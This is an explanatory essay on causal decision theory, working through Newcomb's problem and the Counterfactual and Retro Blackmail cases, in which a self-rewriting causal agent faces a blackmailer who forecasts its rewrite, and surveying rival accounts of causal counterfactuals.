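# Threats based on a forecast of how a causal decision-maker will rewrite itself

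## What is a causal decision-maker, and why would it rewrite itself?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Philosophers have argued over it since the 1970s, mostly using cases in which somebody predicts the chooser's act beforehand. In one of the odder cases, a blackmailer targets a computer program that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. On Monday she reads the code and forecasts what the program will turn itself into on Tuesday, when it will be able to rewrite itself. She sends a threat only if she expects the rewritten program to pay, so a program that refuses threats would be safe from her. Nothing the program does on Tuesday can change Monday's forecast, but if she forecasts well, the forecast and the rewrite will match. The puzzle is whether a causal reasoner in that position has any reason to make itself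 refuse threats.

### The causal counterfactual and Newcomb's problem

An agent compares acts by averaging the values of each act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. CDT and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), use different probabilities. CDT uses the probability that an outcome would come about if the agent did the act, while EDT uses the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent did it.

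The two can differ a great deal, as a standard example in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* shows. If you learn that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot John F. Kennedy, you conclude that somebody else did. But if Oswald had not fired, Kennedy would have survived his visit to Dallas, unless a second gunman was waiting. To reach the second answer, you keep the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, change only that decision, and work out what would have happened next. A supposition of this kind, which changes only an act and its effects, is called a causal counterfactual.

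The statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives the same procedure in algebra. Sjölander represents the world as a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its causes. Supposing that the agent does *a* means deleting the equation for the act and replacing the act with *a* in the others. Anything not causally downstream of the act keeps its old value. A CDT agent picks the *a* with the highest E(U(*a*)), the expected utility under the modified equations. An EDT agent picks the *a* with the highest E(U | A = *a*), the expected utility conditional on the act being *a*.

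Robert Nozick published the standard test case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You can take only the opaque box, or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
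| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor has already made its prediction, so a CDT agent treats it as fixed when comparing its options. If *p* is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, taking that box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A CDT agent therefore takes both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents who take both boxes receive $11,000 on average, compared with $990,000 for those who take only the opaque box.

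Defenders of CDT know these figures and don't think they damage the theory. Arbital reproduces a reply by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a two-boxer called Rachel answers a richer one-boxer called Irene. Rachel grants that she would have been better off as Irene's type. But given her own type, $1,000 was the most she was going to get whatever she did, and she can wish for Irene's options without approving of Irene's choice. Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and defends taking both boxes in versions of the problem that someone could actually stage. Neal's rules require that the chooser have time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, because earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction. Much of the blackmail puzzle depends on this point about timing.

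If somebody offered, before the prediction, to bind a CDT agent to taking one box, the agent would gladly accept, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory*. The predictor will take the binding into account, so accepting it causes a more favourable prediction. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent bound to leave the $1,000 behind whenever the other box is full can expect $990,010, against $11,000 for an unbound one. Causal theorists can accept all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational.

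However, the agent must commit in a way it won't later undo. In another of Arbital's examples, a CDT agent expecting the predictor pays $100 to have an assistant stand by with a gun and shoot it if it takes both boxes. Once the predictor has gone, the same agent would pay another $100 to get rid of the assistant. A private resolution would also fail, because the agent will work out its best act again when the time comes. A rewrite avoids this problem if the new code takes one box without consulting CDT, because the agent no longer uses the causal reasoning that would lead it to send the assistant away.

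### Why nobody threatens a known refuser

In the kind of blackmail at issue here, carrying out the threat would hurt the blackmailer too. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) keeps the word "threat" for such cases and uses "warning" when the speaker would do the same thing anyway. Threats in this sense are hard to believe because, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed, the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after. She has to bind herself, for instance by staking her reputation or by making herself unable to stop. The target must also believe that giving in will help, because people who expect the same punishment whatever they do have no reason to change their behavior. Roger Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, treats this belief as half of any working deterrent.

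The target can also commit itself to refusing. If the threatener knows it has already done so, a threat can gain her nothing and may oblige her to do something that harms her badly. Schelling thought that real obstinacy, or a real failure to understand the threat, might work better than pretending, because it is more convincing. But the target must show its obstinacy before the threatener commits herself, since afterwards it only guarantees that both of them lose.

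One of Parfit's examples comes close to a self-rewrite. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly but wildly irrational, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber's best course is to flee. A more lasting change would be to become what Parfit calls a threat-ignorer, someone who disregards threats even when doing so will be worse for him. If other people can see that he is one, they won't threaten him.

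### The $100 million threat

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined these elements in a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher acquires its source code, which lets her predict perfectly what it will do. She has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it from activating. She is honest and very averse to risk, so she will release the virus and demand payment only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

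| In $ millions | Agent | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, agent pays | −100 | +100 |
| Threat, agent refuses | −150 | −150 |

The virus solves Schelling's credibility problem. Once the blackmailer releases it, she has no further decision to make, and only the agent can still prevent the crash. The scheme therefore depends on her prediction that the agent will pay. Even if she cared only about her average payoff, she would want to be more than 60 per cent sure of payment, since a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 just balances a 40 per cent chance of losing 150.

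Suppose the agent follows CDT and the demand has arrived. The virus has already been released, and the agent's response has no causal effect on that. The agent therefore treats the release as fixed, compares paying $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher released the virus because she had read the agent's code and foreseen that it would pay.

Now suppose the agent deliberates earlier, before anyone has its code, and knows that a theft is coming. Rewriting itself would change the code that the researcher steals, and therefore what she predicts and whether she releases the virus. A causal counterfactual includes all of these effects. If the agent leaves itself alone, she predicts that it will pay and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. If it rewrites itself to refuse, she predicts that it will refuse and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses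 nothing. The CDT agent therefore rewrites itself, and would pay any amount less than $100 million for the opportunity. Rewriting is still the better choice if she makes a fair number of mistakes. Provided that she always threatens payers, being a refuser costs less on average as long as she mistakenly threatens fewer than two refusers in three, because a threatened refuser loses $150 million, and two-thirds of that is $100 million.

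The same agent, with the same preferences, would thus build an agent that refuses to pay if it could prepare beforehand, but would pay if it had to decide after receiving the demand. Soares and Fallenstein count this against CDT because an agent that refuses would never have received the demand, so in their view a procedure that leads to paying has failed to find the best thing to do.

Parfit answered this sort of complaint while defending a theory about self-interest, not CDT. He imagines that someone with a bomb has enslaved him on an island, and that he ends his slavery by making himself a threat-ignorer. The bomb's owner then forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit refuses, as he is now disposed to, and they both die. He argues that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to refuse, and calls this "rational irrationality". A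 causal theorist can similarly say that becoming a refuser was the right choice while it was available, but that an agent that missed it is right to pay the $100 million.

I find nothing in Counterfactual Blackmail alone that forces a decision between these views.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) loses nothing if it gets enough warning, and no agent could do better than that. It can do worse if the warning comes late.

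### Before the copying and after it

Soares and Fallenstein isolate the effect of lateness with a case that involves no blackmail. An agent is going to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Events run in this order:

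1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. The original and the copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. They play.

At time 1, a CDT agent reasons that whatever it writes into its code will end up in the copy too. If it stays as it is, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it makes the change.

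Suppose the agent doesn't take that chance. At time 3 the copy already exists separately, so changing the agent's own code won't change the copy's. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2*p* to the agent and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator and doesn't. The copy reasons the same way and doesn't rewrite itself either. Each gets 1, but each would have gotten 2 if both had rewritten themselves.

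The agent wants the same things at time 3 as at time 1, but how much of the world its rewrite can affect has changed. Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent at time 3 ignores the fact that two identical programs in identical positions will either both rewrite themselves or both leave themselves alone. Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone computes or predicts it. The causal theorist accepts that the two programs will act alike but denies that this gives the agent a reason for its choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperating with a psychological twin is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so. The player does better by defecting, whatever the twin does.

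Both sides agree that if an outside programmer could alter one of the two agents after the copying, she should make it defect, because her change wouldn't affect the other agent. Soares and Fallenstein say this themselves. The two sides disagree about whether an agent that rewrites itself at time 3 is in the programmer's position. Its rewrite also physically alters one machine, but it results from a computation that the other machine is also running. That difference matters for the procedure a CDT agent would adopt if left to rewrite itself, which CDT's critics call Son-of-CDT.

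### The order of events

In the blackmail puzzle, a forecast replaces the copy's move. Here is the sequence of events, with the $100 million demand and the days of the week filled in.

| Event | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Before Monday | Programmers write the original code, which follows CDT |
| Code copied | Monday morning | The blackmailer obtains the original code |
| Forecast made | Monday afternoon | She works out what the agent will have become by Wednesday and whether it will pay |
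| Rewrite | Tuesday | The agent may replace its decision procedure |
| Threat | Wednesday | She releases the virus if she forecast payment |
| Response | By Thursday | The agent pays $100 million, or refuses and loses $150 million |

If the causal agent rewrote itself before the blackmailer copied its code, the blackmailer would see the code of an agent that refuses blackmail, and the agent would be safe. Soares and Fallenstein call it Retro Blackmail when the agent rewrites itself after the copying and the blackmailer forecasts the rewrite from the original code.

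## What does the agent do when the blackmailer has forecast its rewrite?

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't rewrite itself, even though on Tuesday it could change its code, free of charge, so that it would refuse to pay. The blackmailer predicts this on Monday, releases the virus on Wednesday, and gets her $100 million. She would not have threatened an agent that was sure to make the change.

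### Who holds which code

Soares and Fallenstein keep the virus, the demand and the researcher from Counterfactual Blackmail, but now the researcher has only the agent's original code and never sees what the agent turns into. The agent knows this. The researcher knows that the agent will have a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus, so she has to predict what the original program would do with that chance and whether the resulting program would pay.

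The blackmailer may not need to run the program to predict what the agent will do. If she can tell from the code that the agent follows CDT, she can work out what CDT recommends on Tuesday, just as the agent will.

The case requires that the blackmailer receive no news of the rewrite. If she could inspect the new code on Wednesday morning, rewriting would change what she saw, and a causal agent would become a refuser, as it does in Counterfactual Blackmail. Because she has only the old code, she makes the same forecast whatever code the agent is running by then.

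Rewriting itself earlier doesn't necessarily help the agent. If the blackmailer will get an archived copy of the original program rather than the code running at the time of the theft, a rewrite on the previous Sunday affects that copy no more than a rewrite on Tuesday. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say that a CDT agent would turn down the change even if it had the chance before the theft.

### What causal reasoning recommends

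Soares and Fallenstein argue for this verdict without giving a formula, but one follows from their payoffs. Let *d* be the blackmailer's demand and *h* the damage the agent suffers if it refuses. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the blackmailer has forecast a refusal, in which case no threat will come.

The forecast isn't among the effects of the rewrite, so *q* has the same value whether the agent rewrites itself or not. With probability *q* the agent loses nothing either way. With probability 1 − *q* the virus goes out, and then a payer loses *d* and a refuser loses *h*. This gives:

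- expected cost of staying a payer: *d*(1 − *q*)
- expected cost of rewriting to refuse: *h*(1 − *q*)
- amount by which rewriting looks worse: (*h* − *d*)(1 − *q*)

With a demand of $100 million and damage of $150 million, the figures for three values of *q* are as follows.

| Probability of a "refuse" forecast | Cost of staying a payer ($ millions) | Cost of rewriting ($ millions) | Rewriting looks worse by ($ millions) |
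|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is never negative, because the damage is larger than the demand. So the agent doesn't need to know *q* to decide. Becoming a refuser makes it worse off if a threat arrives and no better off if none does. This argument has the same form as the causal argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

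The blackmailer can also follow the argument and conclude that the agent will still be a payer on Wednesday. She doesn't need to know *q* either, unless the agent is certain of a "refuse" forecast. An agent that realises this should expect a "pay" forecast, which puts it in the top row of the table, where rewriting looks worst.

Soares and Fallenstein note in a footnote that a CDT agent that knows it is about to face retro-blackmail might pay a significant sum to avoid being patched into an agent that refuses to pay. The sum depends on how likely the agent thinks the copy of itself in the blackmailer's forecast is to avoid the patch. If the agent is certain that the copy would avoid it, they say, the agent would pay $49 million.

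The figure comes from the top row. The agent expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so it would spend up to $50 million to keep the old code. After spending $49 million to stay a payer, the agent pays the blackmailer $100 million, for a total loss of $149 million. By its own estimate, it is $1 million better off than if it had accepted the patch. At *q* = 0.9 it would spend only up to $5 million.

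### When the agent expects no threat

The bottom row of the table is a tie because an agent that is certain of a "refuse" forecast expects no threat, so it doesn't matter to the agent how it would respond to one. CDT therefore gives the agent no reason for or against the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein slightly overstate the case when they write that a CDT agent would never make the change. An agent with this belief would make it if it also had a rule of rewriting itself whenever the options tied.

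Such an agent would also be right about the forecast. A perfect forecaster would find both the belief and the tie-breaking rule in the original code, conclude that the agent will be a refuser by Wednesday, and leave it alone. The agent's belief therefore fits its choice in two outcomes. In one, it expects a "pay" forecast, stays a payer and loses $100 million. In the other, it expects a "refuse" forecast, rewrites itself and loses nothing.

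Intermediate values of *q* are unstable. For example, an agent with *q* = 0.9 prefers to stay a payer. Once it notices this preference, it should expect a perfect forecaster to have predicted it, so *q* drops to 0.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues call a policy "ratifiable" if all its actions are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Here staying a payer and rewriting are both ratifiable. An agent that expects to stay a payer would lose an extra $50 million by rewriting itself, while one that expects to rewrite itself would lose nothing by staying a payer.

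A tiny doubt or expense is enough to prevent the better outcome. If the agent has a one-in-a-million doubt about the forecast, rewriting looks $50 worse. If it has no doubt but the rewrite uses a dollar's worth of electricity, rewriting looks $1 worse. In both cases a CDT agent keeps its old code, and a perfect forecaster foresees that, so the agent's confidence was misplaced.

Errors in the forecast can have the same effect. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in ten. Then even an agent that fully expects to rewrite itself can put *q* no higher than 0.9, and at 0.9 it does $5 million better by staying a payer. The tie survives if her only mistakes are to spare some payers, because an agent that is sure it will refuse can still count on her leaving it alone. A blackmailer this cautious might make only that kind of mistake.

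A small advantage could also break the tie in favor of the rewrite. If the new code deterred other blackmailers who could read it, CDT would count that as an effect of the rewrite. At *q* = 0.9, a benefit of more than $5 million would justify the change. However, the agent could get the same benefit more cheaply with code that refuses everyone except blackmailers who worked from the old program.

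CDT permits the better outcome under special conditions, but doesn't give the agent a way to reach it. An agent that starts out expecting a "pay" forecast uses that expectation to evaluate the rewrite, so it judges the rewrite to be a $50 million mistake.

### Two lines of reasoning about the patch

Soares and Fallenstein write out the thoughts of two imaginary agents, each considering a patch that would make it refuse all future retro-blackmail. Both first observe that blackmailers will decide what to do by working out how an instance of the agent started from the original code would behave.

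The first agent reasons that this instance will make its own choice. If the instance takes the patch, blackmailers will stay away, and what the agent does now makes no difference. If the instance declines, blackmailers will come, and the agent will be better off if it can still give in. The agent therefore declines the patch.

The second agent reasons that the instance will consider the same patch and reach the same conclusion. If the agent takes the patch, the instance will too, and anyone reading the original code will predict this and make no threat. A threat will come if both decline, so the agent takes the patch.

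The two agents agree about the payoffs, the blackmailer's methods and what the patch does. They disagree only about whether to suppose that the instance's choice changes along with the agent's own. In the formula, the first agent uses a single value of *q* for both options, while the second uses *q* = 1 for rewriting and *q* = 0 for staying a payer. By the second agent's calculation, rewriting costs nothing and staying a payer costs $100 million.

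Soares describes the first agent's mistake as thinking that it is already too late to patch itself when it isn't. CDT agents do repair some of their weaknesses, as the agent in the copying case does if it acts early enough. But when a CDT agent assesses the patch against retro-blackmail, it finds no benefit and a possible loss. An agent that relies on CDT to find its own faults will therefore leave this one in place, so the blackmailer doesn't have to prevent the repair. The agent can install any code it likes on Tuesday, and an agent with different original code would have protected itself.

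Tuesday's rewrite is in one sense too late, because no physical process leads from it back to the forecast. Soares doesn't deny this, but objects that CDT treats the simulated instance as logically independent of the agent because it is causally independent. The first agent does talk this way when it calls the instance's choices independent of its own.

A causal theorist can be certain that the agent and the instance will choose alike and still hold that the agent should ignore this when comparing its options, because its choice has no influence on the instance's. That premise may fail if the agent can't tell whether it is itself the blackmailer's simulation, since, as Neal points out for Newcomb's problem, a simulated chooser's decision causally affects what the predictor does.

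### What payers and refusers end up with

| Agent's result in $ millions | Forecast says "pay" | Forecast says "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays a payer | −100 | 0 |
| Agent becomes a refuser | −150 | 0 |

CDT compares the two results within each column. With a perfect forecaster, however, the agent can only end up in the top-left or bottom-right cell, and Soares and Fallenstein compare those two results. The payer loses $100 million and the refuser loses nothing.

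The bottom-left result would be right for an agent that became a refuser through a change the blackmailer could not have forecast. Suppose the original code follows CDT, and on Tuesday an unforeseeable hardware fault turns the agent into a refuser. The blackmailer has forecast payment, so she releases the virus, and the agent loses $150 million. CDT's estimate of the cost of rewriting is accurate for this agent, and also for one altered by an engineer whose plans the blackmailer knew nothing about. The critics object that an agent's own decision to rewrite itself is nothing like a hardware fault, because the decision comes from the code she has read.

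Payers lose more than refusers even when the blackmailer's forecasts are imperfect. If she classifies each kind of agent correctly nine times in ten, payers lose $90 million on average and refusers lose $15 million. A CDT agent that knows both averages still won't become a refuser on Tuesday, because doing so wouldn't change the forecast she has already made.

Sjölander proposes a way of scoring decision theories that helps explain how both sides can be confident in their figures. A theory's score is the average result people would get if somebody intervened to make them follow it, for instance through education. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the act can't affect the prediction because the prediction comes first, but the chooser's decision theory may affect it. CDT does better than EDT if the theory has no effect on the prediction, and worse if the theory determines it.

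The same scoring gives opposite rankings in Retro Blackmail, depending on when the agent's theory is set and whether the blackmailer foresees it. If somebody sets the theory before the programmers finish the original code, CDT scores −100 and a theory that reliably leads to refusing scores 0. If somebody changes the theory on Tuesday without the blackmailer foreseeing it, CDT still scores −100 but the refusing theory scores −150.

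A causal theorist can accept all of these numbers. On her account, the agent lost $100 million because its programmers gave it code that a blackmailer could exploit, and $100 million was the least it could lose given the forecast that resulted. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who discussed functional decision theory in 2018, treats it as standard lore that being irrational can sometimes be better for you, with blackmail as one example. Like Rachel in Joyce's reply, the agent can wish it had started with different code without thinking it chose badly on Tuesday.

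This defence is harder to accept in Retro Blackmail than in Counterfactual Blackmail, where a CDT agent that pays has missed its chance to prepare. Here the agent has that chance, knows what is coming and still declines to prepare. A causal theorist has to defend that choice too, and can do so only by insisting that the forecast was already beyond the agent's control.

In an Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett looks for a causal theory that avoids paying the blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein had concluded that a version of CDT that chooses a whole policy in advance and sticks to it would refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pay in Retro Blackmail. Barnett agrees that an ordinary CDT agent declines the rewrite, but thinks that a policy-based one would accept it. In Barnett's theory, an agent chooses a policy by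 asking what being the kind of agent that follows it would cause. The agent's original code physically embodies the policy and causally influences the copy that the blackmailer studies. The agent therefore reasons that a policy of paying would bring on the threat, so it rewrites itself to refuse.

Barnett adds the condition that the original code must already lead the agent to follow the policy-based theory. If the blackmailer finds ordinary CDT in that code, she will correctly forecast that the agent will pay.

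## Does a causal counterfactual hold the forecast fixed?

The agent's case against rewriting assumes that the blackmailer would have made the same forecast on Monday whatever the agent did on Tuesday. Yet the agent also believes that her forecast will match what it does. The two beliefs are consistent, but only if "would have" is understood in a particular way.

### Cutting the graph

A causal graph has a point for each event and an arrow from each event to whatever it directly influences. In Retro Blackmail, one chain of arrows runs from the original code to the forecast and then the threat. Another runs from the original code to the rewrite and then the agent's response. Both chains lead to the agent's loss, which depends on whether a threat comes and how the agent responds. No arrow joins the rewrite to the forecast.

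To work out what would happen if the agent did something, Soares and Fallenstein use a procedure devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often called surgery. It is the same operation Sjölander performs on a set of equations, applied to a diagram. You find the point that stands for the act, erase every arrow leading into it, set it to the act you are considering, and follow the remaining arrows forward. Here is the procedure applied to a rewrite that makes the agent refuse to pay, when the blackmailer has forecast that it will pay.

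| Event | What settles it before the surgery | Result after the surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | The programmers | Still follows CDT |
| Forecast | The original code | Still "pay" |
| Threat | The forecast | She still releases the virus |
| Rewrite | The original code | You set it: the agent becomes a refuser |
| Response | The rewrite | The agent refuses |
| Loss | The threat and the response | $150 million |

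The agent expects its rewrite to match the forecast because the same code produces both. If you learned that the agent had rewritten itself, you could infer that its code was the kind that leads to rewriting, and from that infer a "refuse" forecast. Surgery removes the arrow from the code to the rewrite, which the first inference depends on. In the altered graph the rewrite comes from outside, so it is no longer evidence about the code. An agent can therefore be certain that its rewrite will match the forecast and still give a threat the same probability under both options.

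Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, states the general rule as a constraint on causal supposition. If you are certain that a state of the world is causally independent of your acts, supposing that you do one of them does not change that state's probability. This is why *q*, the agent's probability of a "refuse" forecast, had the same value for both options.

It still feels as though the agent could secure a good forecast by rewriting itself. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow calls such feelings an illusion of control and illustrates them with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always have the same contents. Both hold $100 if a predictor expected you to take Lefty, and $10 if she expected you to take Righty. You are certain that she predicted correctly. According to EDT, you should take Lefty, even if it costs you up to $90 to do so. According to CDT, you should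 be indifferent between the boxes. Gallow imagines a friend who can see into the boxes and watches you pay for Lefty. Whatever she sees, you could have had the same money for free, because your choice affects what you ought to believe about the contents but not the contents themselves.

The same test applies to the blackmail. Suppose an observer has seen Monday's forecast. If it was "pay", she hopes that the agent keeps its old code, since a refuser would lose another $50 million. If it was "refuse", she doesn't mind either way. So she never hopes for the rewrite, whichever forecast she has seen. I don't think this settles the matter, because an observer who has read "pay" and trusts the blackmailer is sure that the rewrite she hopes against won't happen anyway. But it shows that the causal verdict doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance of the forecast.

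Soares and Fallenstein, who think CDT gets Retro Blackmail wrong, also describe a case in which surgery saves the agent a lot of money. In Evidential Blackmail, the agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this. An EDT agent pays, because payers who get the message have no scandal and lose only $100 million, while refusers who get it lose $150 million. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Agents disposed to pay lose $100.2 million on average, and agents disposed to refuse lose $0.6 million. A CDT agent refuses because it cuts the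 link between its payment and the scandal.

So critics of CDT can't simply restore every correlation that the surgery removes. They need a reason to keep the link between rewrite and forecast but cut the link between payment and scandal. Soares and Fallenstein try to base that reason on the fact that the forecast, unlike the scandal, depends on what the agent's own algorithm outputs.

They also complain that CDT doesn't specify how to draw the graph. A real machine's choice arises from a great many transistors, and the theory gives no rule for grouping them into one node. If the agent's node included the original code as well as Tuesday's choice, it would come before both chains, and intervening on it would change the forecast. A causal theorist can answer that on Tuesday the agent cannot alter code that the blackmailer copied on Monday, so the code is not part of the act. That seems right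 to me as far as it goes, but it makes the verdict depend on where someone draws the boundary of the act.

### Had the agent chosen differently

In ordinary English, a question about what would have happened can have more than one answer. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara retells an example of Frank Jackson's. Fred teeters on the edge of a high roof and then steps down. You say that if he had jumped, he would have died. A friend replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Neither claim seems false. You held fixed the fact that there was no net, while your friend held fixed Fred's unwillingness to jump without one and imagined a past in which there was a net.

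The philosopher David Lewis called your friend's kind of counterfactual backtracking, and argued that only the other kind tells us about the effects of an act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a version of CDT on such conditionals. With O standing for each possible outcome and V for its value, the expected utility of an act A is:

U(A) = Σ P(if A, then O would follow) × V(O)

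The blackmailed agent's choice depends on which reading goes into that probability. On Lewis's standard reading, the forecast was already in place on Tuesday, so the virus would go out with probability 1 − *q* whether or not the agent rewrote itself. On a backtracking reading, the agent can reason, as Fred's friend does, that it would have rewritten itself only if its original code had been different, and that the blackmailer would then have read different code, forecast a refusal and left it alone. On this reading, the rewrite costs the agent nothing, while staying a payer costs it $100 million.

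The backtracking sentence is acceptable English, but acting on it is a mistake. If Fred reasons that he would jump only over a net, and jumps in order to have a net beneath him, he dies.

That comparison helps the causal theorist, perhaps too much, because nobody in it places nets according to what Fred will do. Suppose instead that someone studies everyone who climbs the stairs, puts out a net for those who are going to jump, and is never wrong. Then everybody who jumps lands safely. The causal theorist's advice stays the same, since the net is either there or not by the time Fred reaches the edge, but there are no longer any dead jumpers to support it. Retro Blackmail is closer to this second case. With a perfect forecaster, no agent whose original code leads it to rewrite ever pays the $150 million that counts against rewriting under CDT.

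### When the code settles the choice

On the standard reading, the agent keeps the past as it was and changes only the choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that anyone who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict its behaviour perfectly. This makes the standard reading hard to apply to such a program, because the code, the inputs and the laws governing the hardware allow only one choice on Tuesday. If the agent in fact stays a payer, at least one of these would have had to be different for it to rewrite itself.

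Under determinism, if you had chosen differently, either a law of nature would have failed or the past would have been different. The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* points out that you have no causal control over the distant past or the laws, so it seems that you should hold both fixed. But together they entail what you will do, so you can't hold both fixed and vary your choice.

On Lewis's account, the world in which you choose differently matches the actual one until shortly before the choice, when a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, leads to the different choice. For the agent, the miracle might be that on Tuesday morning a transistor fails to switch when physics required it to. The blackmailer made her forecast on Monday afternoon, before the miracle, so the forecast is the same in both worlds.

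The philosopher Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws intact and lets history differ all the way back, but only in microscopic detail. Everything large enough to notice remains as it was. The microscopic differences would have to first have a noticeable effect on Tuesday, for example through a stray particle that flips a bit in the agent's memory. The forecast and the copied code are presumably large enough to notice, so this account also holds them fixed.

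On both accounts, the supposed rewriter is therefore much like a malfunctioning machine. The loss of $150 million is the right figure for an agent that becomes a refuser through an unforeseeable hardware fault, but critics had objected that a decision is nothing like a hardware fault. A causal theorist who follows Lewis or Dorr has to say that such a fault is exactly what we should imagine when we suppose that the agent does something it doesn't in fact do. The supposition uses the smallest available change that yields a different choice, which doesn't imply that rewriting would be a fault if the agent really did it.

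The philosopher Arif Ahmed used bets to turn the dilemma into an argument against CDT itself. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow, 2021) adapts one of his examples, in which you are certain that the laws are deterministic and never violated, and you must choose between two bets.

| | No law fails | A law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

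A is obviously the right choice, but on Lewis's account CDT recommends B, because B does better whichever option you take. If you take A, you win $10, but if you had taken B, a law would have failed and you would have won $11. If you take B, you win $1, but if you had taken A, a law would have failed and you would have won nothing. Dorr's account has the same problem, except that the universe would have begun differently instead of a law failing.

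Some causal theorists reply that these are not genuine decisions, or that the bets are too outlandish for intuitions about them to count. In any case, the bets don't directly affect the blackmail verdict. They show that CDT can go wrong about whatever a theory of counterfactuals changes to allow for a different choice, and neither Lewis's theory nor Dorr's changes the forecast.

Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* brings the two closer together. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is probably true. In one problem, you bet on D by raising your hand and against it by keeping your hand down, and it seems clear that you should raise it. The other is a Newcomb problem. Let H be a complete description of an early state of the universe that, under D, leads to your raising your hand. You get $1,000,000 if H is true, and another $1,000 if you keep your hand down. Causal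 theorists keep their hands down, because H is about the past.

Fusco sets out a short proof that no single set of suppositions supports both answers. Let *a* be the probability that D and H are both true, supposing that you raise your hand. Supposing that you don't, D and H can't both be true, so let *d* be the probability that H is true and D is false.

- To bet on D, you need *a* to exceed the probability that D is false supposing you keep your hand down, which is at least *d*. So *a* must be greater than *d*.
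- To take the extra money however small it is, you need H to be no more probable if you raise your hand than if you don't. H has a probability of at least *a* in the first case and exactly *d* in the second, so *a* can't be greater than *d*.

The agent's original code is related to its rewrite roughly as H is related to the raised hand, and the reliable working of its processor plays the role of D. If the agent holds its code fixed while supposing that it chooses differently, then under that supposition it must doubt that its processor works reliably.

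Fusco defends CDT by denying that you would have the same probabilities in both problems. As you deliberate, you learn about what you are likely to do, and your other probabilities shift with it, so the proof compares suppositions that start from different probabilities. McNamara lets context determine what a counterfactual holds fixed, to try to get Ahmed's bets right without giving up two-boxing. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests, among other repairs, adding impossible worlds to the standard theory. In such a world, the same code could run on a faultless processor and still make the other choice.

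Gallow's repair is the most direct attempt to say that neither the laws nor the past would have been different. Gallow evaluates a causal counterfactual with a causal model, a set of variables and equations like Sjölander's, and requires the model to be correct. A model is correct only if, among other things, its variables can take every combination of values. A model containing your choice and the laws can pass this test, and so can a model containing your choice and the initial state of the universe. In both models your choice has no influence on the other variable, so that variable stays as it was. A model containing all three fails the test, because the laws and the initial state together necessitate one choice. Gallow can therefore accept that if you had chosen differently, no law would have failed, and that if you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun the same way. But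 Gallow refuses to combine these into a single description of how things would have gone.

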